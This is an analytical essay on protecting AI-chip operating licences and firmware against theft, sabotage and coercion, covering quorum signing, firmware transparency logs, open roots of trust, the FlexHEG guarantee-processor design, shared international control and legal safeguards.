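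A hardware security module (HSM) stops an intruder from copying the key and signing with it elsewhere. In the earlier example of a stolen licence key, the forged licences did not appear in the authoriser's records because the intruder made them on another machine. With an HSM, the intruder would have to stay inside the authoriser's network and send every request to the module. Licensing the 20,000 smuggled chips would add about 460 signatures a second to the 22,700 that lawful chips need. An authoriser that compared the module's count with the requests from registered owners might notice the extra 2 per cent. Removing the intruder would stop the forgeries, and the authoriser could keep using the same key.

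However, an HSM signs whatever an approved computer sends it. DigiNotar's intruder only needed control of the company's servers, and an insider with the right login would not have to break in. An HSM also can't stop an authoriser from refusing to sign a licence. Many modules erase their keys when they detect tampering, which stops a thief from taking them but helps a saboteur who only wants them destroyed. The authoriser therefore needs backup modules elsewhere, and has to guard those too.

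### Separate keys for separate batches

Petrie also suggests using different licence keys for different batches of chips. If an authoriser uses 20 keys for a million chips, a thief who steals one key can forge licences for only 50,000 chips. This works only if the authoriser stores the keys separately. If all 20 are on the same network or under the same administrator's password, one break-in exposes all one million chips. MSI had four Boot Guard keys, and the gang that stole its files in 2023 got all four at once.

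Separate stores do not lower the average number of chips a thief would expose. Suppose each store has a 2 per cent chance of being broken into. If one key controls a million chips, there is a 2 per cent chance that all of them are exposed, for an average of 20,000. With 20 separate stores, the average is still 20,000. The chance of at least one break-in rises to 33 per cent, but the authoriser would almost never lose control of all the chips.

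The damage from losing a key also depends on who gets which batch. If each country's chips share one key, an attacker can destroy that key and stop all of that country's chips without affecting anyone else's. If the manufacturer mixes the batches at random, destroying one of the 20 keys stops about 5 per cent of every large fleet. Mixing makes each key less useful as a weapon against one country, but destroying one could interrupt large training runs everywhere.

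### Quorum signing

In quorum signing, at least *k* of *n* independent key holders must act before a signature is valid. The small numbers used earlier to illustrate signatures also show how two people can share a key. The private exponent was 7, so one holder gets 3 and the other gets 4, and neither needs to know the 7. To sign the fingerprint 4, the first holder raises it to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 31. The second raises it to the power of 4, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 25. Multiplying 31 by 25 gives 775, and dividing that by 33 leaves 16, the same signature that the whole key produced.

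Schemes that let any three of five holders approve a file use more complicated mathematics, but the chip still checks a single signature with a single public key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes another method, in which the chip stores a public key for each holder and counts separate signatures. The chip ignores repeat signatures and signatures from anyone not on its list, and accepts the file when the count reaches the required number, *k*. This method needs more space on the chip but shows who approved the file.

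A higher *k* makes theft harder and obstruction easier. With five holders, a thief must compromise *k* of them, while 6 − *k* refusals block a signature. Suppose each holder has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised and a 5 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. At *k* = 3, the chance that enough holders are compromised for a theft is about 0.008 per cent. Nearly all of this comes from the ten possible combinations of exactly three compromised holders, each with a probability of 0.02³ × 0.98², or about 0.00077 per cent. The rest is the small chance that four or five are compromised.

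| Signatures required | Holders a thief must compromise | Chance of theft | Refusals that block a signature | Chance of a blockade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.6% | 5 | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4% | 4 | 0.003% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.008% | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.00008% | 2 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0000003% | 1 | 22.6% |

Requiring signatures from three of the five key holders looks like a sensible compromise. If all five had to sign, stealing enough keys would be almost impossible, but any one holder could stop the chips by refusing. Holders might also lose their keys. If three signatures are required, the system survives the loss of any two keys, but if all five are required, losing one would disable the chips permanently.

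The 2 and 5 per cent figures are only illustrations, and the assumption of independence often fails. If all five holders use the same model of HSM, one flaw could compromise them together. A one-in-a-thousand chance of such a flaw would raise the risk of theft at *k* = 3 from 0.008 per cent to about 0.11 per cent. At *k* = 5 it would multiply the risk by about 300,000. Several holders may also refuse at once, since allied governments may impose the same sanctions on the same day.

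In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a wallet at the exchange Bybit that required several people to approve transfers. The thieves had altered the software that displayed transactions, so the signers saw an ordinary transfer while approving a transaction that gave the thieves control of the wallet. They did this without stealing the signers' keys or bypassing the approval requirement.

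Operating licences would be especially vulnerable to this sort of attack. The holders of a firmware key might sign only a few files a month, so they could study each one. Nobody can review 23,000 licences a second, so each holder would need a machine that automatically signed for every chip on an approved list. If all the machines took their list from the same database, an intruder who added smuggled chips to it would get every signature needed.

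*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that replacing the whole system could require more signatures than adjusting one setting. It also notes that an update could change the rules for later updates. Three of five holders could therefore use an update to remove the other two, unless the chip required more signatures for that kind of change.

### Longer licences

Longer licences weaken the threat of a cut-off by giving a country more time to respond. They also give an authoriser time to recover from a fire or a cyberattack, though chips built to Petrie's 2025 design would have to stay powered on during that time.

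The drawback of longer licences is that diverted chips also run for longer. Suppose an authoriser discovers that 20,000 chips have been getting licences under false pretences, and stops renewing those licences. If renewal dates were spread evenly, a chip with a seven-day licence would have 3.5 days left on average, and one with a ninety-day licence would have 45. At 40 per cent of an H100's maximum speed, the chips could perform about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> more operations under the shorter licences and 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> under the longer ones. The second figure is about four-fifths of the computation Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model.

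Chips built to the 2025 design lose their allowance when unplugged, so any that smugglers physically move arrive with none left, however long the licence was. In the 2024 firmware design, licences stored on the chip could travel with it. Longer licences therefore carry less risk from this kind of smuggling under the 2025 design, and a regulator using it could issue longer ones than a regulator using the firmware design.

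Licence length also affects security updates. If each licence sets a minimum firmware version, an owner with a three-month licence can ignore a fix for up to three months. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives three months as an example update interval and proposes making the interval adjustable. Adjusting it is useful in an emergency, but an authoriser could also shorten it to put pressure on an owner. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that a commitment never to issue certain updates would have to be built into an unmodifiable part of the system. A minimum licence length could be fixed in the same way.

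The paper also considers a basic level of performance that nobody can revoke. If a chip always ran at 10 per cent of its normal speed, a country with 100,000 chips would keep the equivalent of 10,000 after a cut-off, which might be enough for hospitals and other essential services. Smugglers with 20,000 chips would also keep the equivalent of 2,000. If someone found a security flaw in the basic version, the authoriser could fix it only with the owner's cooperation.

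A more radical option is to give the authoriser no power to refuse a licence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions that offline licensing could give a verifier visibility without a veto. The verifier would learn how much the chips were used but could not stop them. This would remove the threat of a cut-off but not the risk of espionage, and a government could not use such a system to disable smuggled chips.

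### Offline delivery

If someone can carry licences into a data centre on a storage device, an attacker cannot stop the chips by cutting the network. The site can also stay disconnected, which makes it harder for outsiders to break in or collect telemetry. Similarly, Nvidia already lets air-gapped sites check attestations without contacting the company, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

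Storage devices can also carry malware, and Stuxnet probably reached Natanz on a USB stick. The paper suggests using a data diode, a connection that lets data travel in only one direction. It typically has a light source on one side and only a sensor on the other. A diode pointing into the data centre can deliver licences but cannot carry model weights or telemetry out. It doesn't stop harmful files from entering, so the owner still has to rely on signature checks.

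Data diodes suit the 2024 firmware design because licences for known chips only have to travel inward. The 2025 design also has to send nonces out, and these could carry hidden data. Petrie's variant with predictable nonces might avoid this problem.

Offline delivery doesn't protect against an authoriser that refuses to issue the licence. It may also hide a refusal for a while, because the authoriser can plausibly blame a late courier.

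### Data minimisation

The simplest protection against espionage is to collect less data. A location check can test whether a chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore without collecting data on what the chip is doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes hardware that could combine records from many chips and sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP", without revealing the exact number of operations.

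A series of yes-or-no answers can reveal more than any one of them. Suppose a regulator knows only that a training run used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It asks whether the total was below half that figure, then halves the remaining range with each new question. After ten answers, the range is only about 10<sup>23</sup> operations wide, 1/1,024 of its original width, and the regulator nearly has the exact figure that the owner wanted to keep private. To prevent this, the rules would have to fix the thresholds in advance or limit the number of questions.

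If a regulator needs detailed records, limiting when they are released can reduce the harm from misuse. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests either keeping them on site unless there is an incident, as with an aircraft's black box, or releasing them after a set delay. A competitor who stole year-old load data could not use it to predict a company's next model, although the data might still show how efficiently the company trains.

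O'Gara and colleagues want assurances about which data can leave the chip, and good security at the organisations that receive it. Those assurances would be weak if the authoriser could demand more data as a condition of renewal. Limiting this data also makes fraud easier, since an authoriser that receives only random nonces cannot tell whether they came from a smuggled chip. It does not directly protect against a harmful update or a refusal to renew.

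### Inspectable designs

Owners can't properly check a closed root of trust for hidden functions, so several companies and non-profit groups have developed designs that anyone can examine. OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust built as a separate security chip. Google announced in March 2026 that OpenTitan was available in Chromebooks, with Nuvoton making the chip, and that it expected to use OpenTitan in its own data centres later that year (*OpenTitan shipping in production*, 2026). Customers can buy the chip or have their own made from the published design.

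OpenTitan also supports ownership transfer, which Google says puts owners "in full control of your own update schedule". An owner with this control could refuse a suspicious update, unless an operating licence required the owner to install it.

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that engineers can build into a larger data-centre chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia established it in 2022, according to the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). The specification published by CHIPS Alliance (2024), the industry group that hosts the project, provides for two signatures on firmware. The manufacturer's signature shows that the firmware is genuine, and the owner's shows that the owner has authorised it.

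Requiring the owner's signature on firmware updates, as well as the manufacturer's, would be a strong defence against several of the abuses described earlier. A thief with only the manufacturer's key could not install firmware on a customer's chips, and neither could a government that had secretly ordered the manufacturer to sign it. But the owner has to know what it is approving, and SolarWinds' customers would probably have approved the altered updates. A smuggler who legally owned the chips could also refuse to sign an update that added a licence check, so a regulator could not add controls after sale without the owner's consent.

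Caliptra would take up very little of an AI chip. Bryankel gives its size as about 1.64 million logic gates. At Petrie's four transistors per gate, that is 6.6 million transistors, or 0.008 per cent of the transistors in an H100. The main drawback of an open root of trust is that it covers only a small part of the chip, so firmware that manages the memory or power supply may remain secret.

Publishing a design does not guarantee that it is secure. *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes how Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, tested real OpenTitan chips with the design teams. The tests led to several hardening measures, even though the design had been public for years. Bryankel reports that Caliptra has had independent security reviews and mathematical checks by outside firms. But Caliptra's specification leaves physical countermeasures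 and factory integration to the chipmaker, and does not cover attacks that involve opening the chip.

The specification lists Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server processors as committed users. Nvidia is not listed, but it is one of the four companies on the project's technical committee, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). CHIPS Alliance also says Nvidia was due to speak at Caliptra-related sessions at an industry summit in October 2026.

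### Public logs of signed firmware

A customer who receives a signed update normally cannot tell whether other customers received the same one. A public log would help by listing the fingerprint of every firmware file the manufacturer releases. The log's operator could add entries but could not change or delete old ones without detection.

The operator protects the log by combining the fingerprints of its files into one summary, which would change if any file changed. In a log of four files, the operator combines the fingerprints of the first two into a new fingerprint, does the same with the other two, and then combines the two results into the summary. A customer with the first file can confirm that it is in the log by recomputing the summary, and needs only the second file's fingerprint and the combined fingerprint of the third and fourth to do so. In a log of a million files, this takes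 only about 20 fingerprints.

Suppose a government orders a manufacturer to send special firmware to one data centre. If the manufacturer leaves the file out of the log, the customer's check fails. If it logs the file, everyone else can see an entry that matches no release they received, and researchers can ask what it is for.

For this to work, the customer must confirm that a file's fingerprint is in the log before installing the file. The customer must also compare its copy of the log's summary with copies that other customers or independent observers hold, because a dishonest operator could show one customer a false log. It must then make sure that the chip is running the file that the customer checked. Attestation helps with this, but a customer who distrusts the manufacturer may not want to rely on a root of trust that the manufacturer designed. The customer or an outside researcher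 must also investigate unexplained entries.

With Caliptra's two signatures, the owner could refuse to sign any file that isn't in the log. A manufacturer could also build the check into the chip, which would then reject unlisted files even if the owner neglected to check.

A log cannot prove that the manufacturer has signed nothing else. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that a signature proves someone signed an update, but proving they did not sign one would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the key. A signed update could therefore be missing from the log, and it would work on any chip whose owner did not check that it was listed.

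A log shows whether customers got the same file but not whether the file is safe. It would not expose a file that every customer receives but that misbehaves only on chips with certain identity numbers. If the manufacturer published the source code, outsiders could look for instructions that target those chips, try to build the same file from the code and compare the fingerprints.

Logs of this kind already protect other systems. Google's Chrome browser has required new website certificates to appear in public logs since 2018, partly because of the DigiNotar breach. Google also keeps a log for the software on its Pixel phones. Apple uses one for the servers that handle some of the iPhone's AI tasks, and a phone sends its data only to servers that prove they are running software listed in the log. There is no known equivalent for the firmware of AI chips sold to other companies.

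### Imaging sampled chips

Someone at a factory could add a hidden off-switch to chips whose design doesn't include one. To detect this, inspectors can take finished chips apart, photograph their circuits layer by layer and compare the pictures with the design. This destroys the chips, so inspectors can check only a sample.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests testing about one device in 1,000. If 1,000 altered chips are in circulation, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or 63 per cent. (The paper's footnote mislabels this formula as the chance that none is sampled, which is 37 per cent.) Inspectors could test an altered chip and miss the alteration, so the chance of catching the attacker may be lower than 63 per cent, the figure the paper uses. The paper also suggests saving money by imaging only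 some of the sampled chips. If inspectors imaged one in ten, their chance of imaging an altered chip would fall to about 10 per cent.

Assigning chips to customers at random would make it much harder to sabotage a particular customer. Suppose a saboteur wants 100 altered chips in a data centre that buys 1 per cent of a factory's output. Under random allocation, the saboteur must alter about 10,000 chips to get 100 to the target. The sample would then almost certainly include at least one altered chip, and inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of imaging one even if they imaged only a tenth of the sample. Sampling is much weaker against someone who alters only ten chips and doesn't care who gets them, because the chance of selecting any of them is about 1 per cent.

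In 2023, researchers from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tested how well imaging detects hidden changes to chips. They compared images of four chips with design files that contained 40 small differences, and found 37 of them. The three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, made with a 28-nanometre process. The H100 uses a much finer process. O'Gara and colleagues warn that smaller features and more layers of wiring make hidden changes harder for defenders to find, although they also make it harder for attackers to target a particular circuit.

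Imaging compares a chip with its design, so it cannot detect a harmful function that was in the design from the start. Finding one would require auditing the design. Imaging also cannot reveal what a later firmware update will do.

Another approach is to use parts from several manufacturers, so that the owner does not have to trust any one of them completely. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests attaching three small checking processors to each AI chip, each from a different manufacturer, and acting on the majority's answer, so that one altered processor could not decide the outcome alone. But the paper warns that using several manufacturers may increase the risk that someone compromises one processor and uses it to sabotage the chip.

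### What is available now

Without changing the chips it has already sold, a manufacturer could store its firmware key in hardware security modules (HSMs), require several people to approve each signature, and publish a log of the firmware it signs. Customers could then check the log before installing an update. Requiring the owner's signature as well would generally need a chip whose root of trust supports it. Several of the other safeguards are for operating licences, which no AI chip needs yet.

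| Safeguard | Existing commercial or practical use | Status for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security modules | Banks and certificate authorities | Manufacturers could use them now for signing keys |
| Separate batch keys | Computer makers use several firmware keys | Proposed for operating licences |
| Quorum signing | Cryptocurrency wallets; ICANN needs at least three of seven officers to use its root key | Possible now for firmware; no known prototype for licences |
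| Longer licences | Ordinary software licences | Proposed |
| Offline delivery | Software licence files and data diodes | Available for attestation; proposed for licences |
| Data minimisation | Privacy settings in many products | Engineers have demonstrated location checks on the H100 |
| Inspectable root of trust | OpenTitan in Chromebooks | Caliptra is designed for such chips; Google and Microsoft have committed to it for their own cloud silicon |
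| Public firmware logs | Pixel phones and Apple's AI servers | No known log for chips sold to other companies |
| Imaging of sampled chips | Chipmakers use similar methods to investigate faults | Proposed as a routine check for hidden controls |

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions one existing prototype of the wider system it proposes. The prototype measures a chip's power use in fine detail. Petrie's security blocks have not yet been built.

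## Legal limits, outside audit and shared control

Splitting a licence key among several holders protects a buyer only from someone who can't control enough of the holders to sign a licence. Suppose an authoriser splits its key among Nvidia, the US Commerce Department, and an American cloud company, bank and university, and any three can sign a licence together. A thief would have to compromise three organisations, but the US government could take control by passing one law that binds all five. If all the holders answer to one government, only that government's own laws and courts can restrain it.

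### A referee inside the chip

Rival states have trouble finding an inspector they both trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and two colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes using a device as the inspector. In this design, known as FlexHEG, each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, a second chip that handles all data going in or out. The guarantee processor can sign statements about the AI chip's work and, if configured to, block work that breaks a set of rules.

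Guarantee processors can enforce a limit on the computation used in a training run without a regulator having to see the model or the data. Each one attaches a signed receipt to its chip's results, recording the computation used to produce them. If the limit is 10 units, and one chip contributes 4 units and another 5, a third chip that combines their results receives receipts for 9. It can add one more unit before its own guarantee processor stops the run.

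If someone tries to open the enclosure, a circuit wipes the secret keys and can also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The designers keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor and give it no remote trigger, to keep saboteurs from setting it off from a distance. A technician might still set it off by accident.

### Who could change the rules

The rules would have to change as AI does, so the guarantee processor accepts signed updates. The designers leave open who signs them.

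| Who can change the rules | What protects the chip's owner | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | Nobody else can add a restriction | A regulator can only punish an owner who refuses to report |
| One regulator | That government's laws and courts | The government can write rules that hurt a rival's industry |
| Several governments, unanimously | Any of them can veto a new rule | One refusal can block an urgent repair |
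| A large majority of governments | No single government can impose a rule | The majority can act against the minority |

An owner in the first row can still commit to a rule for a fixed period, such as six months, and prove to others that it cannot remove the rule early. Two rivals could exchange such commitments without giving anyone else power over their chips.

If every government must approve each update, a dispute over the next version could stop every chip, because updates expire after a set period to force owners to install the next one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests letting some of the governments extend the old version. If there are three blocs and two must agree to an extension, those two can threaten to let the chips stop working unless the third gives way. If one bloc can extend the old version alone, it could publicly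 agree to stricter rules while secretly keeping its own data centres on the old ones. As a possible remedy, the paper suggests keeping each government's key in a device that will not sign two conflicting versions, but it leaves the details to further research.

Under majority voting, a group of states could slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country, perhaps to make that country share its technology. A great power would therefore want enough votes to block any change. If *k* of *n* votes pass a rule, the paper gives that number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. For example, if 10 of 15 votes pass a rule, a state with five votes can't block it because the others still have ten, so it needs six. The designers also consider dividing a state's votes among independent representatives, but expect states to make their representatives vote together, a problem that would also affect the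 five American key holders.

David Dalrymple, who devised the original concept, wanted the first rules to limit all later ones, so that nobody could ever add a backdoor or make chips report to the authorities. He and his co-authors now think this is probably infeasible in early versions. Somebody would have to define "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a chip to detect them, in code that nobody could correct afterwards. They also doubt that the people with the power to set the rules would choose to limit that power.

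A simpler protection is to make updates voluntary. Owners would install only those that gave them more freedom, so buyers would be safe from new restrictions. But smugglers could also refuse updates that repaired flaws in the controls.

### What the designers concede

FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version of the device is feasible, but accept that early versions may have to compromise on security. High physical security could take several years to achieve. The first systems might rely on locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras.

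Nobody could fully trust the early enclosures, so inspectors would have to check them. They would need a register of who owned each chip and probably where it was, which Dalrymple had hoped to make unnecessary. The register would give officials much of the information that makes tracking data attractive to spies.

Shared control could also make a security failure worse. A state that found a flaw could free its own chips from the rules, then refuse to sign the repair or any other change, leaving its rivals' chips bound. The designers say that even the possibility of this might make such an agreement unacceptable to important states.

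They acknowledge that a global system for controlling computing power could be badly abused. Their main answers are to require several governments' consent or to build devices that can verify claims but not enforce rules. They argue that verification alone gives governments no new power to coerce. That is right about the hardware, since an owner can decline to report. But owners could still feel pressure to report if refusing meant losing access to new chips, as it might for neoclouds that refuse Fleet Intelligence.

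### How ready shared control is

In his April 2026 taxonomy, Ansari rates 20 mechanisms as deployable now, achievable in the near term, in need of research and development, or speculative. Some mechanisms have different ratings for different versions. Physical inspection and export controls are deployable now. FlexHEG verification and off-switches built into the chip need research and development, although they are among the mechanisms a treaty would need most.

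Remote disablement also needs research, and he calls it politically speculative because importing countries would probably object. Sharing the power to disable chips among independent jurisdictions might reduce those objections, but he has found only outline proposals for this, with no detailed design. He also rates joint approval of training runs as speculative and knows of no prototype. His ratings are based on his own reading of published work, not a survey of experts, and secret projects may be further ahead.

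Ansari lists four open questions about joint approval: how to manage the keys, what to do if a signatory doesn't respond, how to choose the signatories, and how much delay the process would add. The second is hard because a missing signature could mean a refusal, a power cut or a war, and the chip has no way to detect which. Counting silence as refusal would let any signatory stop the system by doing nothing, while counting it as consent would let an attacker get a signatory's approval by cutting its cables. One compromise would be to extend existing permissions for a fixed time when a signatory doesn't respond, but never approve anything new. This would protect running chips, but it would also give diverted chips the same extra time.

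### Choosing the key holders

Two of the five key holders might be American, two from the buyer's region and one from a neutral country. If three must sign, neither side can approve or block anything alone. The neutral holder decides every dispute, so both sides have reason to bribe, threaten or spy on it.

A holder's independence depends on more than its nationality. A Brazilian official whose signing device is in Virginia could lose it to an American court order. A holder whom the vendor can dismiss will find it hard to refuse the vendor. A company that is independent of governments might still gain if a competitor were cut off. Buyers would need to know who appoints each holder, where the device is and who pays for it.

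*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that smaller states could act together as one approver. It also describes an openly coercive arrangement in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing, so that a country that had fallen behind could demand a slowdown or a share of the technology. This arrangement would spread the power to coerce more evenly without removing it.

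Two blocs of states could also share control of a chip by each building a guarantee processor to the same specification. The chip would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. Neither bloc could use a backdoor in its own processor to approve forbidden work, but either could stop the chip by making its processor give a wrong output.

The US and its chipmakers would have to agree to give up control they now have. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that adoption, not engineering, is the main obstacle to governing AI through hardware. It suggests that manufacturers would prefer one multilateral standard to several national ones. That is plausible, since one standard could cost less to comply with, but it doesn't explain why Washington would let other governments veto its decisions about American chips. Buyers could insist on a share of control as a condition of purchase, but only if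 they had another supplier.

### Legal limits in bills and contracts

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes between an agreement's rules, the institutions that enforce them and settle disputes, and the technical mechanisms that check compliance. It examines only the technical mechanisms, and not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. Many technical studies do the same, so some of the legal protections a chip owner would want exist only in other fields.

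| Legal limit | What exists | What is only suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow purpose | The Chip Security Act's June text says it doesn't direct officials to require kill switches | FlexHEG's designers suggest limiting controls to real threats to international security, by law or even constitution |
| Notice and appeal before disablement | An early draft of the Act required due process, according to CSIS; the June text does not | A hearing before an authoriser refuses a licence |
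| Exemptions for hospitals and other critical users | Sanctions law has humanitarian exemptions | Fallback rules that keep critical AI systems running |
| Limits on intelligence use of tracking data | US export law restricts public disclosure | A ban on giving the data to intelligence agencies |
| Audit by a party the buyer trusts | Britain had Huawei's telephone equipment examined | Rival states review a chip design together |
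| Compensation | No known bill or contract covers a chip cut-off | Money held by a neutral bank |

A right of appeal is useful only if the chips keep running in the meantime. With seven-day licences, the chips of an owner who won in court after a month would have been idle for at least three weeks. Existing export law is a poor model because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions from the usual rules on judicial review, and BIS can cut a company off from American exports for up to 180 days without warning it first. An operating licence law could require renewals to continue during an appeal, except for chips that the authoriser could show were stolen. Smugglers would also appeal to gain time, so the court would need a short deadline.

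Hospital exemptions are hard to define because many hospitals rent computing from cloud companies. If one hospital customer exempted a whole data centre, any operator could gain the exemption by signing up a hospital. A law could instead guarantee hospitals enough chips for their normal work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes introducing governed chips through subsidised pilots in national health systems, farm advice and education. If those chips needed operating licences, hospitals would be among the first to depend on the licences, so the exemption would have to be in place before the pilots began.

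The June text's instruction to prioritise confidentiality is weaker than a ban on sharing tracking data with intelligence agencies. A vendor could promise in a contract not to share the data, but a valid government order would override the promise.

A contract can oblige the vendor to resist such orders. In April 2025 Microsoft said it would challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and would write this commitment into its contracts with European governments. It also promised to keep a backup of its code in Switzerland. A chip vendor could make a similar promise about licences, although it might lose in court. A code backup would be less useful for chips, because a customer with the source code still couldn't sign firmware.

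Compensation might deter a vendor from refusing licences carelessly. At two dollars per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips would cost their owner $4.8 million a day. Compensation would do less to deter a government that puts strategy before money, as the US did when it restricted the H20.

### Audits that buyers can trust

From 2010 a centre in Banbury, England, examined Huawei's equipment for British telephone networks. Huawei paid for the centre, but its staff had British security clearance, and a board led by a British intelligence official oversaw it. In 2019 the board reported serious engineering faults, which officials did not blame on the Chinese state. The board could give only limited assurance about security, partly because the examiners could not be sure that the code they inspected was the code running in the networks. A buyer auditing AI chips would need a way to confirm this, and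 even then could not tell from the audit whether the vendor would refuse a licence the following year.

CSIS wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to lead an independent review before Congress requires chip controls. NIST is well qualified, but it and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department. NIST also approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that many cryptographers believe the National Security Agency deliberately weakened, and withdrew it in 2014. A foreign buyer might reasonably want a second auditor. FlexHEG's designers suggest that experts from rival states examine a design together and make the engineers justify each choice, because a subtle weakness can be almost impossible to find afterwards.

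### What nuclear inspectors can do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they find, using seals, cameras and samples. Ansari sees a chip registry as the equivalent of those records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access to data centres can often replace technical checks that are not ready.

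IAEA inspections show that states will admit foreign inspectors to sensitive sites under agreed limits, and that the inspectors can catch a false declaration without having an off-switch for the site. In 1992, samples from North Korea indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. The agency's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council the next year.

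Inspectors nevertheless depend on the state's cooperation. North Korea expelled them in December 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A state can also reject particular inspectors, and in 2023 Iran rejected several of the most experienced. Chips are harder to track than nuclear material because they don't give off radiation that border detectors can pick up.

The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers also get special treatment. They choose which of their civilian facilities to offer for inspection, and each can veto action by the Security Council.

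### What the root key ceremonies show

ICANN uses the internet's root key at ceremonies held about four times a year, in California and Virginia. The key is stored in hardware security modules, and volunteers from several countries keep the physical keys to boxes holding the smart cards needed to operate the modules. At least three of a site's seven volunteers normally attend. They follow a published script while a camera streams the event, and outside auditors check the records.

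In February 2020 a jammed safe delayed a signing ceremony by four days. When the pandemic stopped travel that April, some volunteers sent their keys to ICANN's staff, who signed enough material for nine months instead of three. Signing in advance kept the system working, but for that ceremony those volunteers gave their share of control to the organisation they were supposed to check. An authoriser could similarly issue licences in advance, and a buyer would want to know who could use absent holders' keys.

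The ceremonies show that a small group can guard an important key in public for years, but not that it could restrain a government. Both sites are in the United States, and ICANN is a Californian non-profit. The volunteers also have no say over which countries' domains are in the root zone. They help approve the working keys that Verisign, an American company, uses to sign the zone.

In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to withdraw Russia's internet domains, and ICANN refused, saying its job was to keep the internet working. The refusal came from ICANN's policy, not from how it stored its key. An authoriser whose job included stopping misused chips could not refuse a similar request for the same reason.

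### If a great power refuses

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* uses a simple model of when a great power would keep an agreement on AI. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, and losing an AI race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose winning is worth 1.5, the first side to break the agreement has a 75 per cent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent. Breaking the agreement is then worth 1.5 × 0.75 × 0.9, or about 1.01, slightly more than keeping it.

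The paper presents these values as enough to keep both sides in the agreement, but by its own formula a side would do slightly better by breaking it. For cooperation to be the better choice, the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 11 per cent, or 56 per cent if winning were worth 3 instead of 1.5. Quick detection helps because the other side can respond before the violator gains a lead. If breaking the agreement first gave no advantage, the chance of winning would be 50 per cent, and with winning worth 1.5, cooperation would be the better choice even with no risk of catastrophe.

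Real governments will not agree on these numbers, and a leader who expects to win easily may ignore the risk. A state that can make its own chips can also leave a shared system by producing new ones without the controls. The US could order American manufacturers to do this, and foreign key holders could not stop it. They could still keep existing chips running abroad if enough of the key holders were beyond Washington's reach and the American holders could not block a renewal. This would protect the buyer until it needed new chips.
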